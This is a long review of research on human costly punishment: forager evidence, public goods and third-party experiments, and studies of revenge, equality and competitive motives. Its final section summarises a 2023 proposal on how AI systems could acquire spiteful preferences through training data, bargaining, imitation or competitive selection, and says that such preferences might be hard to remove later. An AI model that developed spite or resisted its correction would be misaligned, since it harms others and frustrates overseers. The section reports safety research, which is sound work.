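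### From living foragers to the Pleistocene

Arguments about ancestral punishment rely on living or recently observed people because gossip, rebukes and refusals to share leave no fossils. These observations can refute claims that something is impossible or universal. Since some foragers cooperate while mostly ignoring shirkers, costly punishment of free riders can't be necessary for all human cooperation. Turkana herders show that several hundred people can organise punishment without a state, but not that Pleistocene people did so, because herding began only after the Pleistocene ended.

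Estimates of how common a practice once was are much less reliable. Colonial governments treated executions as murder, so people had good reason to hide them, and Boehm thinks his count is therefore incomplete. States have also taken over some punishments and made others illegal. If ethnographers had visited the same peoples several centuries earlier, they might have seen more violence, and possibly more public punishment.

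Foraging societies also differ in ways that affect punishment. In a reply to Guala, Anne Pisor and Daniel Fessler cite a sample of 340 hunter-gatherer societies, a quarter of which were settled. People in the settled societies couldn't avoid a cheat as easily as the Hadza can. If many people in the Pleistocene lived beside rich fisheries or in other places they were unwilling to leave, they may have relied more on fines, beatings and expulsion than the small mobile bands that researchers discuss most.

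## When punishment leaves groups better off, 2008–2025

People who can't leave a rich fishery may have to punish cheats, but doing so doesn't necessarily leave them with more fish. Punishment takes time and uses up goodwill even when it works. Researchers who call it effective may mean that people contributed more, that the offender behaved better afterwards, or that the group earned more even after paying for the punishment. An experiment can find any one of these without the other two.

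In the four-player game, a group earns 80 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything, a gain of 48. A player who spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider destroys 16 in total. Three such fines in a round wipe out the gain from full cooperation, so a group that needed them every round to keep everyone contributing would earn no more than a group of free riders. Contributions can also rise without any free riders changing their behavior, if people who were already willing to contribute give more because they expect others to do the same.

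### Short games and long ones

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students from the Boston area play a repeated game in pairs. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit so that the partner gained 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the partner. In some sessions, players could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, and pairs played just over three rounds on average.

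| | Choices to cooperate | Choices to punish | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gains 2, no punishment | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| Partner gains 2, punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Partner gains 3, no punishment | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| Partner gains 3, punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. In the first version, each cooperative choice adds 1 unit to the pair's total, defection only moves a unit from one player to the other, and each punishment destroys 5 units. For every hundred choices, punishment led to 31 more cooperative ones, which added 31 units, but the punishments destroyed 38. Dreber and colleagues found no significant effect on earnings in either version.

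The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version none of the top five earners ever punished. High earners usually responded to defection by defecting, while low earners were more likely to punish. Dreber and colleagues concluded that costly punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for another purpose, such as forcing others into submission.

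However, their game made punishing a poor alternative to defecting. A player who punished also gave up the unit she would have earned by defecting, so punishing left her 2 units worse off than defecting and took only 3 more from her partner. In a pair, defecting also penalizes only the offender, whereas in a larger group, as Sripada pointed out, people who withdraw their cooperation hurt everyone. The experiment is good evidence that punishing is unwise when you can simply stop cooperating with one person, but much weaker evidence about punishment in groups.

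Later that year, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton published *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their study, they suspected that earlier experiments had been too short to show the benefits. Their groups of three stayed together for up to 50 rounds. Bryner explains in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that players in the 50-round games earned far more with punishment than without it, because they contributed more and soon had little need to fine anyone. Discover magazine adds that average earnings dropped sharply in the final round, when players had no later rounds together to protect.

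The two results are compatible, since Dreber and colleagues had said that punishment might raise earnings in longer games. But the experiments also differed in that players in Boston knew who had punished them and could retaliate, while those in the 50-round games did not know.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012, *In the long-run we are all dead*) tested whether this mattered by having 120 students in Melbourne play the four-player game for 30 rounds in fixed groups. Ten groups could not punish. Another ten could punish anonymously, once a round, at the usual 1:3 ratio. In the last ten, players could see who had fined them and keep fining one another within the round until everyone had stopped or run out of tokens.

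| | Contributions, rounds 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | 23.53 | 22.67 |
| Anonymous punishment | 14.76 | 23.55 | 27.69 |
| Open punishment and retaliation | 12.53 | 23.45 | 24.34 |

Anonymous punishment did not raise earnings in the first half of the experiment but clearly raised them in the second. When players could retaliate, they contributed nearly as much, but some feuded and spending on punishment never declined. These groups did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment or significantly less than groups with anonymous punishment, so with only ten groups of each kind, the experiment can't show that retaliation cancelled the benefit.

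Even long games usually give players the same number of new tokens every round, however badly the last one went, so these games leave out the way losses from punishment can build up. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) compare this with hunters who punish a companion for shirking. The fight leaves both of them weaker for the next day's hunt, so the group may catch less, eat less and be weaker still the day after. People tend to punish most heavily at the beginning, when such losses have the longest time to build up. But if the hunters never punish, cooperation may break down.

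### Combining the evidence

In *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* (2011), Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined the results of many earlier experiments. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that punishment increases cooperation. Balliet and Van Lange's 2013 analysis of experiments in 18 societies found that punishment had a larger effect in wealthier, more trusting societies. Raihani and Bshary note that it also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if punishment had worked. Both analyses were about cooperation, so neither settles whether punishment made groups earn more.

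Experiments by different teams also differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their results disagree. To address this, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game within a single experiment. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could see one another's earnings, and some could pay to reward people as well as punish them. The price of fining someone and the size of the fine also varied.

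The 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. These conditions covered about 180 versions of the game, each with and without punishment. In the first wave, one group played under each of 320 conditions. In the second, 8 to 12 groups played under each of 40 new ones. *Science* published the study in April 2026 (MIT Sloan, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research*, 2026).

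To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues calculated each group's *normalised efficiency*:

(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

A score of 0 means the group earned the same as a group that never contributes or punishes, and a score of 1 means it earned as much as a group that contributes everything and never punishes. In the four-player game, three full contributors and a free rider earn a total of 116 tokens, which gives a score of (116 − 80) ÷ 48, or 0.75. If one contributor then spends 4 tokens to reduce the free rider's earnings by 12, the group has 100 tokens left and its score drops to 0.42.

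Scores can fall below 0 if people punish a lot, and rise above 1 if they reward one another. In one game, 15 players agreed over chat to spend all their coins on rewards, and they earned so much that the researchers excluded them.

| | First wave, no punishment | First wave, punishment | Second wave, no punishment | Second wave, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
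| Normalised efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, people contributed more with punishment and earned less, although the fall in earnings in the second wave was not quite statistically significant. Without fines or rewards, a group's score equals the share of its tokens that it contributes, so if punishing had cost nothing, contributions of 80% would have given a score of about 0.80 instead of 0.63. Punishment used up roughly a sixth of what full cooperation could have added. This is only an estimate, because some games allowed rewards and the two averages weight the games differently.

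Estimates for individual games varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment lowered efficiency by 44% in the worst case, from 0.72 to 0.40, and raised it by 29% in the best, from 0.63 to 0.81. The study's abstract reports a larger rise of 43%, but that figure comes from the first wave, where the researchers had to pool similar games because only one group had played under each condition. Even the second-wave extremes are probably exaggerated, because only about 37% of the variation among the 20 estimates reflects real differences between games, and chance is likely to have affected the highest and lowest estimates most.

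### Why communication matters

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to train a statistical model, which then predicted how much groups in the second wave would earn with punishment. The most useful information was whether players could chat. Scrambling that information increased the model's errors by 60%. The next most useful feature was whether tokens started in the common pot, so that players withdrew them instead of contributing them. Scrambling that increased the errors by 18%.

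The researchers suggest that players who can talk may agree in advance on what everyone should contribute and what will happen to those who don't. A fine is then less likely to look arbitrary or provoke revenge, and players can avoid all punishing the same offender at once. The experiment did not test these explanations. The model may also overstate the importance of chat. Chat helps people cooperate even without punishment, and in the first wave the model had only one group's earnings as a measure of how well people did without punishment. Data on whether players could chat may simply have made up for that poor information.

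Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. That seems to conflict with the Melbourne experiment, where anonymous punishment eventually left groups better off without any chat. This may be because punishment had much more room to raise contributions in Melbourne, where students contributed only about a quarter of their tokens when they couldn't punish, compared with nearly three quarters for the online participants.

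The fee for imposing a fine and the size of the fine mattered least for predicting earnings, although researchers have studied both heavily. The ratio between them may still be important for finding out why people punish.

Fifty-three researchers and 500 members of the public tried to make the same predictions. On average, each group did hardly better than someone who guessed the first-wave average every time, and none of the 553 people beat the model. The model explained only about half of the variation. Abdullah Almaatouq, who worked on the study, warns against applying the results directly to problems such as vaccination or recycling, according to MIT Sloan.

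### What people do after a fine

Punishment leaves groups better off in long games largely because people soon stop needing to use it. There is only weak evidence that free riders start cooperating because they were fined early on.

In the two-player experiments described earlier, a fine had no additional effect on free riders once researchers allowed for how much their partners had cooperated. Raihani and Bshary cite similar results from larger groups, and several experiments in which people cooperated less after being punished. In other experiments, cooperation increased only after light fines or only in the early rounds. People seem to regard punishment as morally dubious, so a fine can destroy the target's goodwill.

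Oliver Kirchkamp and Wladislaw Mill found more free riders when players could punish than when they couldn't. Total contributions still rose, because conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do, gave more. The possibility of punishment may have reassured them that others would contribute too, though in this experiment that expectation was wrong.

These results don't show that punishment fails to deter, because everyone in these games, including the free riders who escape a fine, knows that others can punish. Comparing fined and unfined free riders measures only what the fine adds to an existing threat. The same problem affects a study of more than 100,000 people convicted of violent crimes, which found that prison was no better than probation at preventing further offences. It compared a harsh penalty with a lighter one, and both groups knew they could be punished again.

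### Punishers who are paid

If a threat works because people learn from it what others expect of them, the punisher's motive should matter. Alam and Rai (2025) tested this in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, using a version of the third-party game. An allocator had $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with a recipient. A witness could then take $5 or $10 from the allocator, whether or not the allocator had split the money. Some witnesses received a bonus for doing so, and the allocators knew about the bonus.

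In the first experiment, with 950 people, allocators shared less often when they faced a paid witness than when there was no witness. An unpaid witness made no difference. In a second experiment of 12 rounds, sharing fell as soon as paid witnesses appeared, before they had fined anyone.

Allocators shared less when the witness was paid, even though sharing then cost them slightly less, so weaker incentives cannot explain the difference. Paid witnesses fined 72% of allocators who kept everything and 23% of those who shared, while unpaid witnesses fined 51% and 8%. With a $10 fine, an allocator facing a paid witness could expect to end up with $12.80 after keeping the money and $7.70 after sharing it, so sharing cost $5.10. With an unpaid witness, the expected amounts were $14.90 and $9.20, so sharing cost $5.70.

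In a third experiment, a computer secretly took the place of the witness. It always took $10 from allocators who kept everything and never took anything from those who shared, so allocators ended each round with $10 either way. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but people who thought the witness was paid still shared less than people who thought the witness was unpaid, and the gap did not narrow. Every allocator faced a supposed witness, so the experiment can't show whether paid punishment carried out without error was worse than no punishment.

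Alam and Rai attribute these results to what allocators infer from being punished. An unpaid witness who fines a selfish allocator appears to disapprove of selfishness, so the allocator can infer that people ought to share and that he will be safe if he does. He can infer neither from a paid witness's fine, because that witness may only want the bonus.

A fourth experiment supports part of this account. When the rules allowed witnesses to fine only allocators who kept everything, people shared more, especially if the witness was paid. But the new rule both made clear what the fines were for and protected anyone who shared from an unfair fine. Fear of unfair fines could explain much of the result without any signal about norms. It could also explain the slow learning in the third experiment, since several rounds of fair treatment don't guarantee that the next will be fair.

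People don't seem to expect paying witnesses to backfire. When 399 recipients could choose a witness, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. They were trying to make the allocator share, but those who chose paid witnesses with severe fines could expect about 20% less money than with no witness.

Paying the witnesses for every fine gave them a reason to fine everybody, but this does not show that all profitable punishment is harmful. The Trentino villages let guards keep a third of the fines they collected, but written charters set out what counted as an offence. A person who punishes a cheat to get better treatment from him has no reason to punish someone who already treats her well.

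### Whether the threat is enough

Clutton-Brock and Parker's explanation of punishment works only if the cheat treats the punisher better afterwards. In Krasnow and colleagues' simulations, a single fine makes a free rider contribute whenever the punisher is present. The evidence on how people respond to fines fits poorly with both. Both may still be right about small communities, where offenders have to live for years with the people who punished them. But anonymity can't fully explain why fines fail in the laboratory, since targets in the two-player games knew who had punished them and often retaliated.

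In Boyd and colleagues' 2003 model, punishment can reduce defection even if offenders never reform, because punished defectors do badly and other people stop copying them. Dreber and colleagues doubted that group selection could have favoured punishment if it left groups no richer. This objection is serious if groups spread by growing faster or being copied, because both probably depend on what people have left after punishing. It matters less if groups spread by fighting. In the 2003 model, the group with fewer defectors tends to win, and a poor group whose men all turn up to fight might well defeat a richer one whose men stay at home.

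The threat of punishment can also work on people who have never been punished. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak let players fine one another without revealing the fines. Nobody could learn from a fine, but fear of punishment could still raise contributions as much as visible punishment. Raihani and Bshary describe another experiment in which people were more likely to help a partner who had a reputation for punishing. According to Bryner, Gächter said that punishment in his own long games "just works as a threat".

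But players in these experiments had good reason to take the threat of punishment seriously, because others could punish them and many people do. If nobody were willing to punish, the threat would work only until someone tested it. An evolutionary account therefore still has to explain why some people carry out their threats, though they may seldom have to. In the 2003 model, punishers lose almost nothing once only mistakes are left to punish. If offenders retaliate, as some did in Melbourne, punishers may keep taking losses long after most of the group has begun to cooperate.

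## Why individuals punish, 2012–2026

Since 2012, psychologists and economists have designed experiments to find out why some people carry out a threat to punish even when they gain nothing by it. In the usual games, a free rider breaks a norm, costs the other players money and ends up richer than they are, so a player who fines him may object to the broken norm, the loss or the inequality.

### Six possible motives

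The table lists the main motives that researchers have proposed, with what a person would do if she had that motive and no other.

| Motive | What the punisher wants | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The offender to treat her better in future | Refuse to pay for a fine that the offender will never learn of |
| Norm enforcement | People to keep a shared rule | Fine someone who wrongs a stranger as well as someone who wrongs her |
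| Revenge | To hurt someone who hurt her | Fine a thief even if he is still poorer than she is |
| Equality | Smaller differences in money | Fine someone only if this narrows the differences |
| Competition | To gain on the target | Fine innocent people too, but nobody at a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:1 |
| Reputation | Onlookers to trust her or fear her | Fine people more when others are watching |

Real people, like the woman in the park, can have several of these motives at once.

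### Revenge and inequality

*Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) reports an online experiment that varied how rich a thief was while keeping the theft the same. The 280 potential victims each had 70 cents. Their partners had 10, 30 or 70 cents and could steal 20. A thief ended up with less than the victim (30 cents against 50), the same amount (50 each) or more (90 against 50). The victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from her partner.

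In an experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe, victims punished thieves more than they punished partners who had taken nothing, but only when the theft made the thief richer than the victim. The researchers concluded that people punish because they dislike having less than a cheat, and found no sign that people wanted revenge for the loss itself. But the experiment had only about 47 victims in each of its six groups, too few to rule out a modest desire for revenge.

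*Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* (Bone and Raihani, 2015) gives the two motives equal prominence. According to Raihani and Bshary, people in that study preferred fines that made both players' earnings equal. When no available fine would do this, punishers often chose the harshest one, which put them as far ahead of the target as possible. Raihani and Bshary interpret this as a sign of competition, although an angry victim who couldn't get a fair outcome might also choose the harshest fine.

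Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people did not reliably punish a player who created inequality without causing anyone a loss. They punished mainly when someone had inflicted a loss, and inequality only affected how they responded to that loss. Paul Deutchman and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that revenge is a strong motive and dislike of inequality a weak one. By contrast, Raihani and McAuliffe describe an experiment in which players randomly given low incomes paid to reduce the incomes of luckier players, who had done nothing wrong. The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge* also reports that unfairness alone can lead people to punish.

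Across the studies, theft is most likely to provoke punishment when it also leaves the victim with less than the thief. The results differ on how much people punish when there is only a loss or only inequality, and this seems to depend on the study's design.

### Fines that the offender never learns of

An offender can't learn from a fine he doesn't know about. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used this fact to separate deterrence from retribution, the wish to make a wrongdoer suffer.

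In their game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplied the money by between two and six. The trustee then decided whether to return nothing, a quarter or a half of one person's share, while a computer decided what the other person got back. The punisher could spend up to 5 more francs to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent. In some games the trustee would receive a message about the fine. In others he would never find out, and he knew too little about the sums to work it out from his final payment.

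The 111 punishers, all men, made decisions in 54 such games, each with different partners. They punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning half, even when the trustee would never know. In these hidden cases, they also punished more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had chosen for him, so a dislike of unequal earnings can't fully explain the fines. The same pattern appeared when the trustee had cheated the bystander, but the desire for retribution was weaker.

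Punishers spent more when the trustee would learn of the fine, as they would if they also wanted to deter him. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that punishers may instead have wanted the trustee to feel bad about the fine as well as lose money. Hidden punishment may also be partly a habit. *Does suffering suffice?* (2020) suggests that people who usually need to protect their reputations may go on punishing when nobody can see them.

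The men's stated motives only partly matched how they punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average as a motive and retribution only 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence spent more on fines the trustee would learn about, relative to hidden ones. But the men's ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden fines. They may not have recognised the motive in themselves, or may have been embarrassed to admit it.

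### Punishing to make an impression

Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people punish on behalf of strangers partly to show that they can be trusted. This signal is believable only if trustworthy people lose less by sending it than untrustworthy people do. Suppose punishing a thief costs an honest woman 5 coins on balance, because her friends reward her for it, but costs a dishonest man 15. If being chosen as a partner is worth 10 coins, only she gains by punishing, so onlookers can reasonably treat punishment as a sign of honesty. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, people trusted third-party punishers more than those who did not punish selfishness, and the punishers were in fact more trustworthy.

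Helping sends a clearer signal than punishing. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, found that people spent more on both when someone was watching, but increased their spending on helping more. Observers also preferred helpers to punishers as partners. In *Why we don't always punish* (2019), 82% of choices favoured third parties who had compensated the victim. Still, people were more willing to trust someone who had punished on another's behalf than a victim who had punished on her own behalf, which makes sense because a victim may just be angry.

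People may also punish to make others fear them. Raihani and Bshary describe a helping game in which people spent more on punishing unhelpful partners when future partners would hear about it. In another experiment, where groups could expel members, people paid to hide that they had punished someone. Being known as a punisher is evidently an advantage in some groups and a risk in others. Reputation is therefore a plausible reason for much everyday punishment, but it explains anonymous punishment only if people carry over habits from situations where others can see them.

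### The competitive function

Raihani and Bshary argued in 2019 that researchers had neglected a simpler benefit of punishment. Weakening a rival can help the punisher even if the rival never behaves better. Female coral gobies, small fish that live in groups ranked by size, may drive out a subordinate that grows too close to their own size, and they benefit from its absence whether or not it learns anything.

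The same can happen between people. Suppose a theft leaves a thief and his victim with 50 coins each, and the victim then pays 10 coins to destroy 30 of his, leaving her with 40 and him with 20. If they then compete for a piece of land, and each person's chance of winning is proportional to their wealth, her chance rises from 50% to 67%, although she is poorer than before. As with Hamilton's spite, the advantage disappears when there are many competitors, so Raihani and Bshary expect competitive punishment mainly where people compete with a few neighbours, particularly over scarce resources.

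Researchers have also found signs of competition outside the laboratory. The Ju/'hoansi mock people who seek status as well as people who shirk, and about 30% of their gossip is unfounded and comes from jealousy or scheming. In surveys in the United States, Britain and India, 14–18% of people preferred taxing the richest at 50% to taxing them at 10%, even though the lower rate would have raised more money for the poor. These respondents may have disliked extreme wealth on principle.

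In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) had 80 people play a public goods game in which final payments depended only on a player's rank within the group, and everyone could see what the others had earned. How much players punished had no clear relationship with what anyone had contributed. By the last two rounds, players who had fallen behind were punishing more, and contributions never recovered. This shows how easily people can use fines to harm rivals when only rank matters. It doesn't show that they usually want to, because the rules gave them no other way to earn more.

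### Six games and nine strategies

In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to separate most of these motives in the same people. They recruited representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States, who played six games online. In each game, another player, the target, either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants said whether they would pay 10 pence to fine the target in each case, making twelve decisions. The fine was 30 pence except in Game D, where it was 10 pence.

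The table gives the participant's money first and the target's second, in pence. In Game F, the target steals from a third player, whose money is in brackets.

| Game | No theft | After a theft | After a theft and a fine | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 10 | 50, 30 | 40, 0 | The thief is still poorer |
| B | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | Theft makes the players equal |
| C | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | A computer decides whether the target steals |
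| D | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | The fine costs both players the same |
| E | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 40, 40 | Theft makes the thief richer |
| F | 100, 70 (70) | 100, 90 (50) | 90, 60 (50) | The participant is only a witness |

Game A distinguishes the desire for revenge from the desire for equality. The victim has lost 20 pence but still has 20 more than the thief. Fining the thief would double the gap to 40, so a victim who wants revenge should pay to do it, but one who wants equality should not. In Game E, both kinds of victim would pay, because the fine hurts the thief and leaves the two players with equal amounts.

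Claessens and colleagues worked out how someone following each of nine strategies would make all twelve decisions, then counted the participants whose decisions matched each pattern exactly.

| Strategy | Whom they would fine | UK | US | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 426 | 447 | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | Thieves in E and F | 65 | 71 | 6.8% |
| Avoid being behind | Thieves in E | 67 | 62 | 6.4% |
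| Norm-enforcing | Thieves in every game except C | 8 | 16 | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | Thieves in A, B, D and E | 9 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Revenge | Thieves in every game except F | 6 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Competitive | Everyone, except in D | 3 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Seek to be ahead | Thieves in B and C | 2 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only people who did not steal, in every game | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| None of these | | 428 | 388 | 40.6% |

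The most common strategy was never to punish. Among the 321 people whose punishment matched a strategy, 265 were egalitarian or wanted to avoid being behind. Only 39 followed one of the two strategies for changing behaviour, deterrence or norm enforcement.

More than twice as many people, 816, fitted none of the nine strategies. Some had probably made mistakes. If people make mistakes in 5% of their decisions, only 54% will follow their own strategy through all twelve. Claessens and colleagues therefore also used a statistical model that allowed for mistakes and for people who chose at random. Never punishing was again the most common strategy, followed by the egalitarian one, and norm enforcement was somewhat more common than in the simple count.

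Other unclassified participants seem to have used strategies that were not on the list. One common pattern was to fine only the thief in Game F, and adding it to the model weakened the support for egalitarian motives. This pattern is hard to interpret because Game F is the only game with a third-party victim and also the one in which theft creates the largest gap between thief and victim.

Another common pattern was to fine thieves in all six games. These people don't count as norm enforcers, despite the resemblance, because they also fined targets whose theft was the computer's decision. Researchers also define revenge differently. Claessens and colleagues expected vengeful people to fine the target in Game C, whereas Crockett and colleagues expected them to spare anyone who had not chosen to do harm. A victim who takes revenge only for deliberate theft would therefore count as deterrent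 in the 2026 study. The table probably understates how many people were reacting to the theft itself.

The games included poor thieves, but nobody had more money than the participant without having stolen, so the study can't show that participants would have punished inequality alone. Some participants who seemed egalitarian may simply have excused a poor person for taking from a richer one, as long as the thief didn't end up richer. Marczyk's finding that people rarely punish harmless inequality makes this more likely. The study is good evidence that relative wealth affects whom people punish, but weaker evidence that they want equality.

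It also counts against a purely competitive explanation of antisocial punishment. Participants sometimes fined people who had not stolen, and they did so about as much in Game D, where a fine couldn't improve their relative position. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, defectors almost stopped punishing at that ratio.

Claessens and colleagues report that 72% of participants who never punished would have reduced someone's earnings if it had been free, so many of them were not opposed to harming people. This fits poorly with the researchers' argument that participants cared little about the price. In addition, 38% of all participants did not believe their decisions affected anyone else's money. The study's conclusions may not extend beyond Britain and the United States, because punishment varies so much between societies.

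### Who punishes, and for what

Participants in the 2026 study also answered questions about their personalities and beliefs, and divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who were more generous were more likely never to punish, and also more likely to punish in the egalitarian pattern. People who scored higher on honesty and humility, or on openness to experience, were more likely never to punish, while extraverts were less likely to abstain.

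Religious and conservative participants were also less likely to abstain. Americans who favoured obedience to authority were more likely to punish to avoid being behind or to get ahead, and less likely to be egalitarian punishers. Americans who believed that God controls events were also less likely to be egalitarian punishers. Age and gender made no difference. The associations were small to medium, and the researchers had not predicted their direction, so other studies need to confirm them.

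Participants who said they were enforcing norms or reducing inequality tended to act accordingly, but those who said they were deterring others did not clearly do so. Crockett and colleagues, by contrast, had found that claims about deterrence matched behaviour. Self-reports are evidently an unreliable guide to this motive.

An earlier study supports Brañas-Garza and colleagues' finding that some people who reject unfair offers are selfish themselves. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) had 453 residents of a Tokyo suburb play the ultimatum game, the third-party punishment game and seven games that measured generosity and cooperation. The last column of the table gives average scores for those seven games, in standard deviations from the average for everyone. The score for people who punished in neither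 of the first two games can be calculated from the study's other figures.

| Behaviour | People | Generosity and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Punished as a witness only | 61 | 0.53 |
| Punished as a witness and rejected unfair offers | 144 | 0.35 |
| Rejected unfair offers only | 119 | −0.33 |
| Did neither | 129 | −0.29 |

Yamagishi and colleagues use the term "spiteful punishers" for the 119 people who punished only by rejecting unfair offers. In a questionnaire, these people were also more drawn to the idea of exploiting a cooperative partner. This is a serious problem for the theory of strong reciprocity, which attributes cooperation and punishment to the same disposition. However, the 205 people who punished as witnesses were generous, as the theory predicts. The spiteful punishers were hardly more selfish than those who punished nobody, so "spiteful" may be too strong a word, and many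 of them may have been ordinary self-interested people who resented a bad offer.

Brain scans showed that the left caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was larger on average in the spiteful punishers. Yamagishi and colleagues infer that these people enjoy making others suffer. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the size of a brain region can't show what someone enjoys.

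Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, asked whether callous people might help to keep others cooperating. From 448 male Canadian students, they chose 31 with high scores on a psychopathy questionnaire and 29 with low scores. Pairs then played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. High scorers were not significantly more likely to defect overall. But after a partner defected, they defected 78% of the time, compared with 68% for low scorers.

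This retaliation is not costly punishment, because defecting earned the player more in that round whatever the partner did, so high scorers may have defected to protect themselves. The researchers did not ask players why they defected. The students were not clinical psychopaths. The statistical test of the difference in retaliation appears to treat each round as independent evidence, although the rounds came from only 60 people.

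Computer simulations based on the students' choices give little support to the paper's title. The high scorers' strategy took over when it competed with the low scorers' strategy and an unreliable version of tit-for-tat, which usually copies a partner's last move. But high scorers earned only 75 points a match against one another, compared with 80 for pairs of low scorers and 100 for pairs that always cooperated. In these simulations, retaliation helped the high scorers' strategy spread but left the population less cooperative.

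### From motive to function

Knowing what these participants wanted doesn't show why selection favoured people like them. Take a victim in Game E who hates being behind. She pays 10 pence to take 30 from a thief who gained 20, so stealing has left him 10 pence worse off. He now has a reason not to steal again, although she wasn't thinking about his future conduct. She has also drawn level with a rival. Her dislike of being behind could have evolved because it deterred thieves, because it weakened rivals, or because groups of such people lost less to theft.

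Revenge can also have more than one function. Crockett and colleagues point out that in models such as that of Boyd and colleagues (2003), defectors don't need to know they have been punished. A person who pays to fine a defector secretly, purely for revenge, is therefore doing what those models require.

Only four of the 2,010 participants in the 2026 study matched the competitive strategy, but this doesn't refute the theory that punishment began as a way to harm rivals, which Raihani (2021) also put forward in *Punishment isn't about the common good*. Punishment by people who hate being behind could serve the same function, even if they don't want to win. This makes the theory harder to test, because the same behaviour also fits the view that punishment evolved to deter.

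If the urge to punish evolved to deter, it should be stronger where deterrence is possible. Crockett and colleagues' participants did pay more to punish when the offender would learn of the fine. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people were more willing to punish a cheat on a stranger's behalf when they thought the cheat would mistreat them too.

Other results count against deterrence as a motive. Raihani and Bshary cite a study in which people judging imaginary crimes paid little attention to whether the offender was likely to reoffend. They also cite several experiments in which people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones, although no later behaviour remained to improve. This increase is hard to reconcile with the view that people punish strangers only because they can't tell when a relationship is over, since these players evidently knew that theirs was ending.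 But punishers also have the least reason to fear retaliation in the last round, so the increase doesn't rule out a role for deterrence in how the urge to punish evolved.

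## What human punishment could teach an AI system trained on it, 2023–2026

AI training data includes people's writing about punishment and records of them carrying it out. These records usually show the act but not the motive. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé and colleagues warned that a system might learn from such records, or from competing with other systems, to want to harm others.

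They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This is close to psychological spite, and it includes vengefulness as well as ill will towards everyone or a particular group. An agent that wants a thief to suffer because he stole is spiteful in this sense, but one that fines him only to stop him stealing again is not.

Macé and colleagues worry mainly about conflict between powerful systems. Suppose two systems must divide 10 units of a resource, and one demands 7. If the other refuses, they fight, which destroys 6 units and leaves each with 2 on average. A system that cares only about its own share will accept the remaining 3. But if it counts each unit its rival holds as a loss of more than a fifth of a unit to itself, it will prefer to fight. Spite doesn't always make conflict more destructive, since a rival that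 expects a refusal may demand less. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to keep the ones they have, so a spiteful preference might be hard to remove later.

### Four routes to spite

Spite could arise as a commitment to retaliate. Others hesitate to threaten a system they know to be vengeful, just as they hesitate to cheat someone with a temper. If systems bargain with one another during training, the vengeful ones may get better terms and score higher, but only if their opponents can tell that they are vengeful.

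Competition can favour spite even when the spite changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose one system has 10 points and its opponent has 11. The first gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of its opponent's, so it finishes ahead by 9 to 8. If developers keep the higher-scoring system, they select the one that harmed its opponent.

The third route is imitation. If a person often retaliates without gaining by it, a system that learns to copy her decisions may acquire a wish to retaliate.

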